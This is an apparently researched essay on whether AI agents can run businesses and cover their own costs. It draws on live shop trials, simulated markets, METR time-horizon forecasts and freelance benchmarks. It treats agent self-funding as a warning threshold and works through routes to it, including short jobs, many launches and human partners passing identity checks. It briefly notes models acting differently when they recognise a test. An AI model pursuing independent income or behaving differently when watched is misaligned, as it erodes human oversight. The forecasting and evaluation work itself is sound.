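Agents that run physical businesses depend more on people, who have to fill the shelves and unlock the door. But people pass by a physical location without any marketing.

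Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first of these businesses, a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was supposed to stock the shop with popular products from wholesalers and sell them at a profit, but it lost money. Anthropic blames some of the loss on its own employees, who talked the agent into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, for much less than they had cost. Andon Labs, which ran the project with Anthropic, had similar results elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* concluded that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

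The office shop then improved. According to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, Andon Labs put a second agent in charge of the shopkeeper and had it set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. The shopkeeper gave less away and the shop became profitable, though perhaps only because the customers had grown tired of asking for discounts. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the business was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted people could do much better. This is the clearest claim of lasting success for an agent in a real business, though Petersson has an interest in making it and the shop's customers work in the same building.

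Nearby customers can also ruin a business. Andon Labs put a similar machine in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, and the business went bankrupt (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

Andon Labs' largest project is a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, snacks and gifts. The agent, which started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had $100,000 and chose the stock, the design and the staff. People did what it couldn't. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs helped sign the lease and deal with permits, and formally employs the staff. After four months the shop was $62,000 down, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. At that rate, the remaining $38,000 would last about ten weeks.

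Rent, at $7,500 a month, accounts for nearly half of the loss. The agent also made expensive mistakes, such as approving every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. But many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first four months, and Andon Labs' founders were not counting on a profit. They told Observer (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026) that they wanted to learn what the agent can and can't handle.

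### Simulated businesses

A simulation replaces the suppliers, the customers and the passing of time with software, so researchers can run the same business many times and compare models under equal conditions. Live trials don't allow this. For example, nobody can rerun the San Francisco shop's opening with a different model.

Andon Labs' best-known simulation, Vending-Bench, gives an agent a vending machine to run. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the business lasts for a simulated year and the score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, some deliveries arrive late or never, and some customers demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. In July 2026, even the top models made a small fraction of that. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment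 and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first at about the same time. Several stronger models have come out since, so the record may well have risen.

An agent that has to pay only for itself might need just a small fraction of $63,000. If it costs $400 a month to run, it needs $4,800 a year, less than 8% of that figure. But the $63,000 is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn from simulated customers, not a record of what people have earned.

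*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a more elaborate market. An agent runs a shop that buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in other countries. The products, supplier prices, minimum orders and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com, whose owner employs most of the researchers. Before opening, the agent picks a line of business and can buy its first stock, which is ready for sale on day one. On each simulated day, it can use more than 60 tools to change prices, order stock, buy advertising and answer buyers, and it decides when to move on to the next day.

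Several features of the simulation make the work hard. The agent never sees the true demand for a product and has to infer it from clues such as search trends and its own sales, and some of the rumours are false. Competitors change their prices from day to day. Selling in a country without the right approval brings a heavy fine. Overheads come out of the account every day, so money left in the bank slowly runs down. If the agent buys too much stock, it has to pay for storage and gets a reduced value for whatever is unsold at the end.

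Pan and colleagues tested 15 leading models. The average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for the weakest model to $188,488 for the strongest, and the strongest models more than doubled their starting capital. But 51% of all runs lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital intact in every run. An agent that has to cover its own expenses can go bankrupt in one bad run even if its average result is good.

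Human-designed strategies did much better. The best, a fixed program that keeps estimating demand and adjusts prices, advertising and stock to match, earned over $377,000, more than twice the best model's average. These programs use only information that the agents could also get, but their designers may still have had an advantage, since they presumably knew how the simulated market worked and could improve a program after watching it run. The comparison shows that the models missed a lot of available profit, but not how well an ordinary human trader would have done.

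### What the simulation supplies

Simulated agents fail less often than human founders. In Business Arena, 49% of runs did not lose money, while fewer than one in five of the ventures in the American surveys were profitable within a year. The two measures differ in many ways, but the size of the gap suggests that the simulation leaves out much of what makes new businesses fail.

The most important thing the simulation supplies is customers. Buyers in Business Arena choose among all available sellers, so a new shop is an option from the start. The agent has to win them over with its price and service, presumably helped by advertising, but it doesn't have to make them aware that it exists. The seven agents on the open internet had 11 visitors between them in three days, too few for skill at pricing or ordering stock to have helped.

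| Business | Model | Starting money | Length | Where the customers came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live iPhone app | GPT-5.6 Sol | $350 | 24 hours | 61 existing users; the agent had to find the rest |
| Seven start-ups | Seven models, one each | $300 each | 72 hours | The agents had to find them |
| Fifteen online businesses | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | – | 77 hours | The agents had to find them |
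| Guide to running an agent | – | $100 | 60 days | The agent had to find them |
| Office shop | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then newer models | – | More than a year | People who work in the building |
| San Francisco shop | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first | $100,000 | Four months so far | Passers-by on a shopping street |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Many models | – | One simulated year | The simulation |
| Business Arena | 15 models | – | Many simulated days | The simulation |

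In the table, businesses tended to make a profit when someone else provided the customers. The San Francisco shop is an exception, as its location on a busy street evidently wasn't enough to bring in buyers for what it sold. The pattern rests on very few real businesses, so it could have another cause. For example, the office shop had far longer to improve than any of the online ventures.

The closest real equivalent to Business Arena is probably a marketplace such as Amazon, where people are already shopping, though sellers pay for access to those shoppers and start without reviews. An agent that did well in Business Arena might therefore do better on Amazon than on its own site, and a trial there would test the same skills more fairly. None of the three online trials with published results seems to have used a marketplace.

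A simulation also supplies tools that work. Business Arena has a tool for every action open to an agent, and its market accepts the agent as a legitimate trader. The agent with the iPhone app spent much of its day trying to get past checks that block bots and to pay a bill with a card it couldn't use. An agent with excellent commercial judgement could still earn nothing if it can't open an advertising account. These barriers could fall quickly if companies decide to welcome agents as customers, or grow if companies tire of spam.

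In a simulation, an agent can change a price and see the next day's sales a moment later, so it can learn from a year of trading without waiting a year or paying a year's bills. A real shop with two orders a week might need months to find out whether a new price is better than the old one. People face the same wait, which is a large part of why new businesses take so long.

Models can also recognise that they are in a simulation, according to ZenML, and may behave differently there. An agent may take risks it would avoid with real customers because cheating in a simulation harms nobody, or it may behave better because it suspects a test. Andon Labs has begun to copy its live businesses into simulations at a given moment and let the agent continue from there. Researchers can then repeat the same situation many times with the details of a real business, such as its stock and past messages,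 although the customers after that moment are still simulated by software.

### What a person could earn in three days

A person working eight-hour days would get 8 hours of work done in a 24-hour trial and about 26 in a 77-hour one. If a template shop takes 40 hours to launch, it would not be open by the end of either trial. Agents have less trouble launching because they write code and text quickly and can work through the night, and several had something on sale within three days. Finding customers is harder to speed up, because search engines take time to list a new site, people take time to answer messages, and a good reputation can take months to build.

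Human sellers wait much longer than three days for their first sale. Shopify's new merchants took 35 days on average, and The Tilt's content creators almost five months. To compare these figures with the trials, suppose that a merchant has the same chance of making a first sale on any given day, and that the average wait is 35 days. The chance of having sold something after t days is then

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/35)

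| Length of trial | Chance that a merchant has made a first sale |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3% |
| 72 hours | 8% |
| 77 hours | 9% |
| 60 days | 82% |

The real chance of a sale is lower, because Shopify's average can include only the shops that eventually sold something. Even at the rate that average implies, there is a 55% chance that seven human merchants would all finish a 72-hour trial without a sale. So the seven agents' result is what one would expect from competent people in the same position, and it can't show that the agents were worse at business than a person.

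In Andon Labs' trial, by contrast, the agents may well have been faster than ordinary merchants, many of whom set up their shops in the evenings. Five of the 15 agent-run businesses sold something within 77 hours, while one or two of 15 human merchants would typically have done so. If the agents were no faster than human merchants, a result that good would happen by chance about one time in a hundred. But the agents lost money on each sale, and a merchant who spent as freely on finding customers might have sold just as much. Some of the businesses, such as Santa Picked Up, were also seasonal, which would bring in buyers sooner.

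Some people earn money in their first three days. One of Shopify's founders sold out within a week of opening, but only after months of preparation. A freelancer who needs 28 hours to win a client and do the work could be paid on the fourth day, or sooner if a former colleague has a job waiting. The most extreme recent case is Jonathan Wilke, a German developer whose site, Outbid.lol, charges companies for places on a public ranking and gives the top place to whoever pays most. CzechCrunch's *Nedařilo se mu v podnikání* reports that he built it in three hours with an AI coding tool and had taken in $132,000 two days later.

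Wilke had expected the site to earn a few dollars. He had worked as a freelance programmer since he was 16, and he already sold a product to software developers that brought in about $10,000 a month. The site became famous after a company paid $10,000 for the top place, which people on social media thought was absurd and argued about. News outlets cover the site that took off and ignore the many similar ones that earned nothing, so his three hours are weak evidence of how long a typical launch takes. His case does show that revenue can arrive within the length of these trials if enough people hear about the site.

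A competent person with no contacts and no audience would therefore probably have earned nothing in 24 to 77 hours. Assuming the same 35-day average wait for a first sale, a trial would have to last about 24 days for half of human merchants to make a sale, and testing whether the business covers its costs for six months would take more than seven times as long. The single agent with 60 days is more informative than the seven agents with 72 hours each, because it has almost three times as many days to make a first sale as those seven combined. A human merchant would sell nothing in 60 days about 18% of the time, so if that agent also ended with no revenue, its failure would be stronger evidence of a weakness in agents than all seven shorter failures together.

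## Whether success on long software tasks predicts success in business

The trials of 2026 ended too soon to show whether an agent can run a business, so a forecast has to start from models' time horizons. If a business takes a competent person 170 hours, a model with a 50% time horizon of 170 hours should succeed at it about half the time. This implies that the best models can already run the quickest kinds of business and will be able to run a modest online shop in 2027. But time horizons are measured on tidy software tasks, and models do much worse on messier work. Most new businesses also fail, even with competent people in charge, and time horizons don't account for that well.

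### The latest horizons

On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its results with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that its task set can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the same model an 80% time horizon of about 4 hours.

Newer figures are higher but less direct. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish about a working week's work, and Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, calculated that estimate from an internal Anthropic index of model ability. The two figures agree fairly well, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

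### From 16 hours to a business

If the horizon doubles every D months, the time it takes to grow from h hours to H hours is

months = D × log₂(H / h)

The time horizon would have to double 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to the 167 hours of a working month. METR's January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole record since 2019. Most recent estimates are close to four months. If the horizon grows from 16 hours in May 2026, it would reach a working month in March 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, June 2027 with four months, or early 2028 with 196 days. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would also reach a working month in the middle of 2027 if it doubled about every four months.

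All of these dates are earlier than mid-2029, the central forecast by Kwa and colleagues. They added that the date could be 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, and that forecast now looks better.

The table repeats the calculation for the businesses whose hours are known at least roughly. Several of those hours are guesses.

| Business | Hours for a person | Months after May 2026, doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
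|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer, first $400 | 28 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Template shop, launch only | 40 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Freelancer, six months | 116 | 8 | 11 | 18 |
| Template shop, six months | 170 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Median American founder working alone | 455 | 14 | 19 | 31 |
| Content business, part-time, until it covers its costs | 530 | 15 | 20 | 33 |
| Content business, full-time, until it covers its costs | 1,950 | 20 | 28 | 45 |

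Assuming the horizon doubles every four months, it passed the two shortest entries in August and October 2026. If human hours were all that mattered, the best models could now find a freelance client and earn $400 about half the time. The 72-hour trial was too short to test this, and nobody else seems to have tested it properly. Giving an agent a few weeks to find freelance work would be a cheap test of the whole idea.

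A tenfold error in the estimate of human hours moves the predicted date by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. An error in the doubling time used to matter far more. In 2025, when the horizon was about eight doublings short of a month, Kwa and colleagues calculated that a doubling time twice as long would delay the date by 4.8 years, while a horizon half as long would delay it by only 0.6 years. With 3.4 doublings left, a doubling time of eight months instead of four would add 13.5 months, about the same as a tenfold error in the hours, so it is now worth finding out how many hours a business takes.

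Requiring more reliability also delays the date. Going from an 80% horizon of 4 hours to one of 167 hours takes 5.4 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives early 2028. This date would matter more than the 50% date for an agent with money for only one attempt.

### Whether the growth will continue

The doubling time could change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. At threefold a year, the 3.4 doublings would take about 26 months.

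Growth could also be faster. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up. If the doubling time for the best models fell to two months, 3.4 doublings would take about 7 months.

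A 167-hour task might also be harder than its length suggests. As some evidence against this, Fithian found that each doubling of human time adds about the same difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. But the longest task in METR's original set takes 30 hours, so extending the pattern to 167 hours is a guess.

### Messier work

Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which their tasks are easier than real work. Because the tasks are scored automatically, they require little judgement about what a good result would be. No task involves cooperating or competing with people or other agents. Few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. In a business, competitors change their prices, an email sent to the wrong list can't be taken back, and the owner has to persuade strangers to buy.

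The researchers checked most of their tasks for 16 features of messy work, such as a limited resource or a changing environment. For tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15 of them.

A new business would probably score about as high as the research paper. Even with eight features, 4.8 more than average, the chance of success on a task would fall from 50% to about 11%. On METR's tasks, each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, so this drop equals the effect of making an average task 11 times longer. That is 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress at the current rate.

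This estimate is rough, because the messiness score explains only a quarter of the variation that task length leaves unexplained. The researchers also chose features they expected to be hard for the models of the time, so newer models may handle them better.

Their main reply to the objection is that messiness has not slowed progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and tidier halves of the set. If that holds for business too, messiness delays the date by a fixed number of months and the horizon remains useful as a warning. But even the messier half was fairly tidy, since none of its tasks had more than eight messy features. A skill that no task requires, such as negotiating with a supplier, could be improving more slowly, and these results would not show it.

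Unclear feedback seems to be the feature most relevant to business. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function when each test carried a penalty. Setting a price is a similar problem, because the seller doesn't know how many people would buy at each price and can find out only by losing some sales.

METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

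Deciding what to sell is much like designing a useful test, because other people judge the result. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately, as with code and maths. A founder may wait months to learn whether an idea was good, so companies will find it hard to train models to make such decisions. Simulated markets such as Business Arena give quick feedback and could get around this problem, if what agents learn there carries over to real customers.

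### Newcomers and insiders

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The gap was widest on a job that involved writing simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The models failed that job in all 30 tries.

A skilled beginner's hours match METR's task lengths fairly well while a shop is new, but less well once it is running. After three months, the owner knows which supplier is slow and which customer has already had a refund. A job that takes the owner 20 minutes might take a newcomer between 1 hour 40 minutes and 6 hours. Owners' reported upkeep hours therefore understate the length of the tasks for an agent that doesn't remember earlier work.

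The comparison between agents and newcomers isn't exact either. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the wider project. An agent running a shop would presumably know how refunds work but forget what it had promised a particular customer. Good notes would help, and an agent can write them much faster than a person.

### Success rates on real work

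AI companies now publish how often their agents succeed at their researchers' own tasks, which is a better test than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's curve to these numbers, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The estimates of 30 to 40 hours for the best models are 14 to 18 times the October figure. That gap is within the range of gaps between contractors and maintainers, so it could come entirely from OpenAI's researchers knowing their own projects well. The horizon on real work doubled about every five months, a little slower than on benchmarks. At that rate, it would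 grow from 2.2 to 167 hours by about May 2029, close to Kwa and colleagues' original estimate.

Reliable success is much further off. Naam puts the 80% time horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons he derives from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, and he argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's published numbers support this, since the curve fitted to them has an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Both values are rough because they lie far below two hours, the shortest task length in the fit. Researchers may also give the models harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

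Low reliability on short jobs would be a serious problem for a shop. If a shop gets ten customer requests a day and an agent handles 80% of them correctly, two customers a day get a wrong answer or none. Some will want refunds, and others will write bad reviews.

Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An agent given one job of each kind would complete all three about 7% of the time, if its chances on each were independent. A business also needs several things to work, including a product, a shop and a way to reach customers, so the agent's weakest skill may matter more than its average success rate.

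### Skills other than programming

Horizons differ a great deal between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks in 2025. The best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours in programming, maths contests and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons were far shorter on tasks that involve using a computer's screen, where models were about two years behind but the doubling time was similar. On one benchmark of such tasks, 75% of failures were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the cause may partly be poor tools. An online business needs screen use to open accounts and place adverts, and two years of growth since then may have closed much of the gap.

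Self-driving cars improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. If business skill grew at that rate, going from 16 to 167 hours would take more than five and a half years. Nobody has measured a growth rate for selling or negotiating, so applying the four-month figure to a business is an assumption.

The method also works only if longer tasks are harder for models, which isn't always true. METR found that models answer questions about long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, and concluded that a time horizon makes little sense there. In SWE-Lancer, a set of 1,400 real freelance programming jobs, it found no significant relationship between a job's pay and whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. Pay isn't the same as hours, but this is the closest evidence on paid work, and an agent choosing freelance jobs could take the well-paid ones it can do. METR suggested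 tracking the share of the total pay that a model earns instead. For a business, the equivalent would be profit over a fixed period.

### When most people fail

METR times only successful attempts, which works when most competent people finish the task. But fewer than one in five new ventures in the American surveys were profitable within a year. An agent that made half its businesses profitable in that time would do more than twice as well as these founders, so a 50% success rate is a much higher standard for starting a business than for fixing a bug.

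People often fail METR's tasks too. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human testers, they got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though the testers were paid for up to eight hours on each task. They consider this artificially low, for the same reasons that led them to leave out failed attempts. Still, the result shows that a horizon is hard to interpret when people fail for reasons other than a lack of time.

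One way to allow for failure is to divide the human time by the success rate. In its study of different fields, METR did this where it knew how often people succeed. On one benchmark, for example, people completed 72% of the tasks, so METR divided the human times by 0.72. Doing the same for the template shop, with a success rate of one in five, turns 170 hours into 850 and delays the date by about nine months. This is probably too much, because it assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, and a founder may give up after 60 hours.

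Another way is to lower the required success rate to that of a person. At METR's average slope, an agent has a 20% chance of success on tasks about five times as long as its 50% horizon, so an agent with a 34-hour horizon would match the human success rate on a 170-hour shop. A 34-hour horizon is within the range Todd estimated for today's best models, and using the lower success rate moves the date about nine months earlier.

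Both adjustments assume that enough skill would eventually make any business succeed. METR checked that each of its tasks was possible by having at least one person complete it, but nobody can check a business idea that way before trying it. Suppose only a share c of the ideas that a founder might pick have enough buyers, and the founder can't tell which. The chance of success is then

p = c · σ(β · (log h − log t))

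where σ, β, h and t mean the same as in METR's formula. If c is 0.4, p never gets above 40%, so the agent has no 50% time horizon for this task however capable it becomes. The true value of c is unknown. About a third of founders do reach a profit within six years, so for ventures like theirs it must be at least a third, and it could be much higher because many founders fail for other reasons. A better judge of ideas would also pick good ones more often, which would raise c.

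An agent may not need to succeed half the time. If ten agents each had an independent 20% chance of building a working business, at least one would succeed about 90% of the time. Copies of the same model would probably pick similar ideas, though, so the real chance would be lower.

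## Whether an agent needs a long project to cover its costs

The case for using a business's hours as a warning mark rests on two premises:

1. An agent can't pay its own way until it can complete a project about as long as starting and running a small business, such as the 170 hours of the invented template shop. If this is false, agents could fund themselves before they reach the mark, and the warning would come too late.
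2. An agent that can complete such a project can pay its own way. If this is false, models could pass the mark without any agent becoming self-funding.

Both premises are doubtful. An agent might cover its costs with jobs that take a person an hour, and if any agent can run a shop, each one may earn little from it.

### Living on short jobs

Many small payments can cover a month's bills as well as one business can. Suppose an agent attempts paid jobs one after another. If q is the chance that an attempt ends in payment, f is the fee and c is the cost of an attempt, the agent makes money on average when

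q × f > c

Suppose a job pays $50, each attempt costs $6 in model use, and clients accept one attempt in five. The average attempt brings in $10, which leaves $4 after model costs. Hosting and web searches cost up to about $88 a month at current prices, so 22 attempts a month would cover them. The average attempt would lose money only if clients accepted fewer than 12% of attempts.

This agent doesn't need a long time horizon, or even a 50% success rate, to cover its costs. With $300, it could pay for 50 attempts, and the chance that all 50 fail is about 1 in 70,000.

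But the cost of an attempt has to include finding the work. If a proposal costs 20 cents to write and one in 20 wins a job, each job costs another $4 to find, which uses up the surplus. If the marketplace also takes 10% of the fee, the agent loses $1 per attempt.

An agent could treat businesses the same way, by launching many and keeping the one that works. Suppose each launch costs $100, one in 20 succeeds, and a success earns $300 a month above its running costs for a year. The average launch then returns $180 on its $100 cost. The agent needs to be able to handle only a 40-hour launch, because upkeep comes later, mostly as short jobs, and only for the businesses that survive. But a 90% chance of at least one success takes 45 launches, or $4,500, far more than the $300 that agents had in Bottleneck Labs' trial. An agent might have to earn that money from short jobs first.

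### How agents do on paid freelance work

Several benchmarks now use jobs that clients paid for, which gives a rough idea of q. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 jobs from Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace that also supplied the jobs for SWE-Lancer. The researchers, who work for Upwork, chose simple, fixed-price jobs with clear requirements, in fields from translation to web development. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and graded the agents' work. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion they had marked critical or important.

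Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40% of the jobs without help, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each completed about 20%, the same rate as in the invented example. After one round of comments from a human expert, the rates rose to 51%, 32% and 34%. These are models from 2025, and they couldn't search the web, so current agents would probably do better.

The agent's choice of jobs matters as much as its average success rate. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 68% of the web and software jobs but only 21% of the administrative ones. If each completed job paid $50 and each attempt cost $6, it would keep an average of $28 per attempt on web and software jobs and $4.50 on administrative ones.

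*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It uses 240 projects selected from past work bought from freelancers, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

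In the first results, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators most often complained of poor quality (46% of deliverables) and incomplete work (36%), and about one deliverable in six had corrupted files. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate rose to 15.8% in under eight months. The center, which developed the benchmark with the data company Scale AI, also gave the newer agents more help, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

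The center capped spending at $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The 240 projects were worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each, so the caps can be compared with an agent's average earnings per project if it attempted all of them.

| Agent | Projects passed | Average earnings per attempt, if it passes projects of average value | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
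| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

An agent that spent up to its cap would at best break even. Most attempts cost less than the cap, but the earnings estimate is probably too high as well. In the first results, agents tended to pass the cheaper projects, and the best one passed 2.5% of projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. If Fable 5 followed the same pattern, it would earn about $45 per attempt. With price cuts since then, its $150 cap would fall to about $80 on Fable 5.2. The best agents therefore seem to be near break-even on this kind of freelance work, before they spend anything on finding clients.

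The Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they took a professional and found that the agents' success rates did not fall as the hours rose. Agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. METR found something similar when it compared pay with success in SWE-Lancer. These results seriously weaken the idea that an agent has to work its way up to longer jobs before it can earn a living, although with success rates this low, a modest effect of length would be hard to see.

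These results all leave out part of the job. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimisation, and projects that involve talking to the client. The benchmarks also give the agent every job, so they don't measure how often a client would have hired it.

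### When clients have the same model

Short jobs are useful to an agent only while people still pay for them. A client who can get an acceptable product description from a chatbot for a few cents has little reason to pay a person or an agent $50 for one. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. It also cites a count by the data company Vollna, in which posted projects fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, with writing down 32%. Entry-level projects fell by another 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

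Spending seems to be shifting toward longer and more complicated work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. If that continues, agents could become more likely to need long projects, because clients will do for themselves the short jobs that an agent can do. But the remaining market may still be large enough, since a 30% fall in a market of hundreds of thousands of jobs would hardly affect an agent that needs 22 a month.

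### When any agent can run the shop

Competition also weakens the premise that an agent able to complete a business project can support itself on the income. Suppose an agent runs a profitable template shop using a model that anyone can rent. Anyone can start another agent with similar instructions, and it pays to do so as long as a new shop would earn more than it costs. Each new shop takes some customers or charges less, so prices fall toward the cost of running the model, plus hosting and fees.

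For example, suppose 100 people a month buy a $20 template and each shop costs $400 a month to run. Sales total $2,000 a month, so five shops can break even. If a sixth opens, each takes in $333 and they all lose money. If competition halves the price and no more people buy, only two shops can cover their costs, no matter how many agents are able to run one.

Competition therefore limits how many agents can fund themselves, but it doesn't necessarily prevent all of them from doing so. The shops that remain still cover their running costs, which is all that self-funding requires. They lose the surplus that would have covered losses in a bad month or paid for a better model or another copy of the agent.

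The outlook is worse for an agent with an expensive model. One month of the same activity costs about $80 on the cheapest model in the earlier comparison and nearly $5,000 on the most expensive, so a shop that relies on a top model will fail once a cheap one can do the same work. A shop may also face rivals that don't need to cover their costs because a person or company pays their bills.

Upwork (2026) reports that the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13%. Total earnings from this work therefore rose by about 65%. The figures don't show how many freelancers shared the money, or whether earnings per contract fell because prices dropped or because contracts became smaller.

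Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a freelance market in which every worker was an AI agent. In each round, an agent either bid for jobs or trained to improve its skills. A formula replaced the clients and weighed an agent's reputation somewhat more heavily than its price. Eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 100 rounds. On the jobs it won, the model with the largest market share (15%) bid an average of 55% of the client's budget, the lowest of any competitor.

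When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut each other, prices kept falling, and they spent less time improving their skills. The simulation also let each agent take several jobs at once, as copies of a model could. The more jobs each agent could take, the more the agents with the best reputations dominated the market. Prices could fall a long way because the agents' scores counted their fees but not the cost of running the agents. Real agents would at some point have to stop cutting prices or run out of money.

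### What could protect a margin

A shop can keep a margin if it has something that a new copy lacks. An early entrant may have 200 good reviews before its first imitator opens. A newsletter's readers won't switch to a new one just because it is cheaper. A shop's sales records show which designs sell and which customers come back, and a rival using the same model can't see those records.

The simulation by Chiu and colleagues gives some support for this. With only one type of job, a few agents took most of the work, and the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.70. With 64 types of job it fell to 0.24, because agents could build a reputation in their own niche. Upwork likewise reports that earnings rose 45% for freelancers doing more complex work with AI, so people who add judgement or knowledge of a field seem to keep their margin.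 It is uncertain whether an agent could do the same, since rivals can rent the same model and whatever judgement comes with it.

Reputation may also matter less in hiring than it did. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. In the work most exposed to language models, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who gets hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. The change is small, so a good record still matters a lot.

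An agent could cover its costs with a shop that is profitable only briefly. If a shop costs $200 to launch and earns a surplus of $100 a month for four months before competitors copy it, it makes $200 overall, which the agent can use to open a different shop. The agent would then depend on finding a new idea every few months, and most ideas fail.

### Obstacles that take a person no time

Some requirements for earning money take a person few or no hours to meet, so a measure based on hours barely counts them. One example is passing identity checks for bank and payment accounts, though a human partner could do this for thousands of agents in return for a share of their income.

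Platforms also decide whom to admit. *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) reports that clients' agents have been posting jobs on Upwork for work the agents can't do. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said the agents weren't having much success so far, but she expected more of this demand. If agents can hire people successfully, they could get past many obstacles, but they would have to pay the people they hire.

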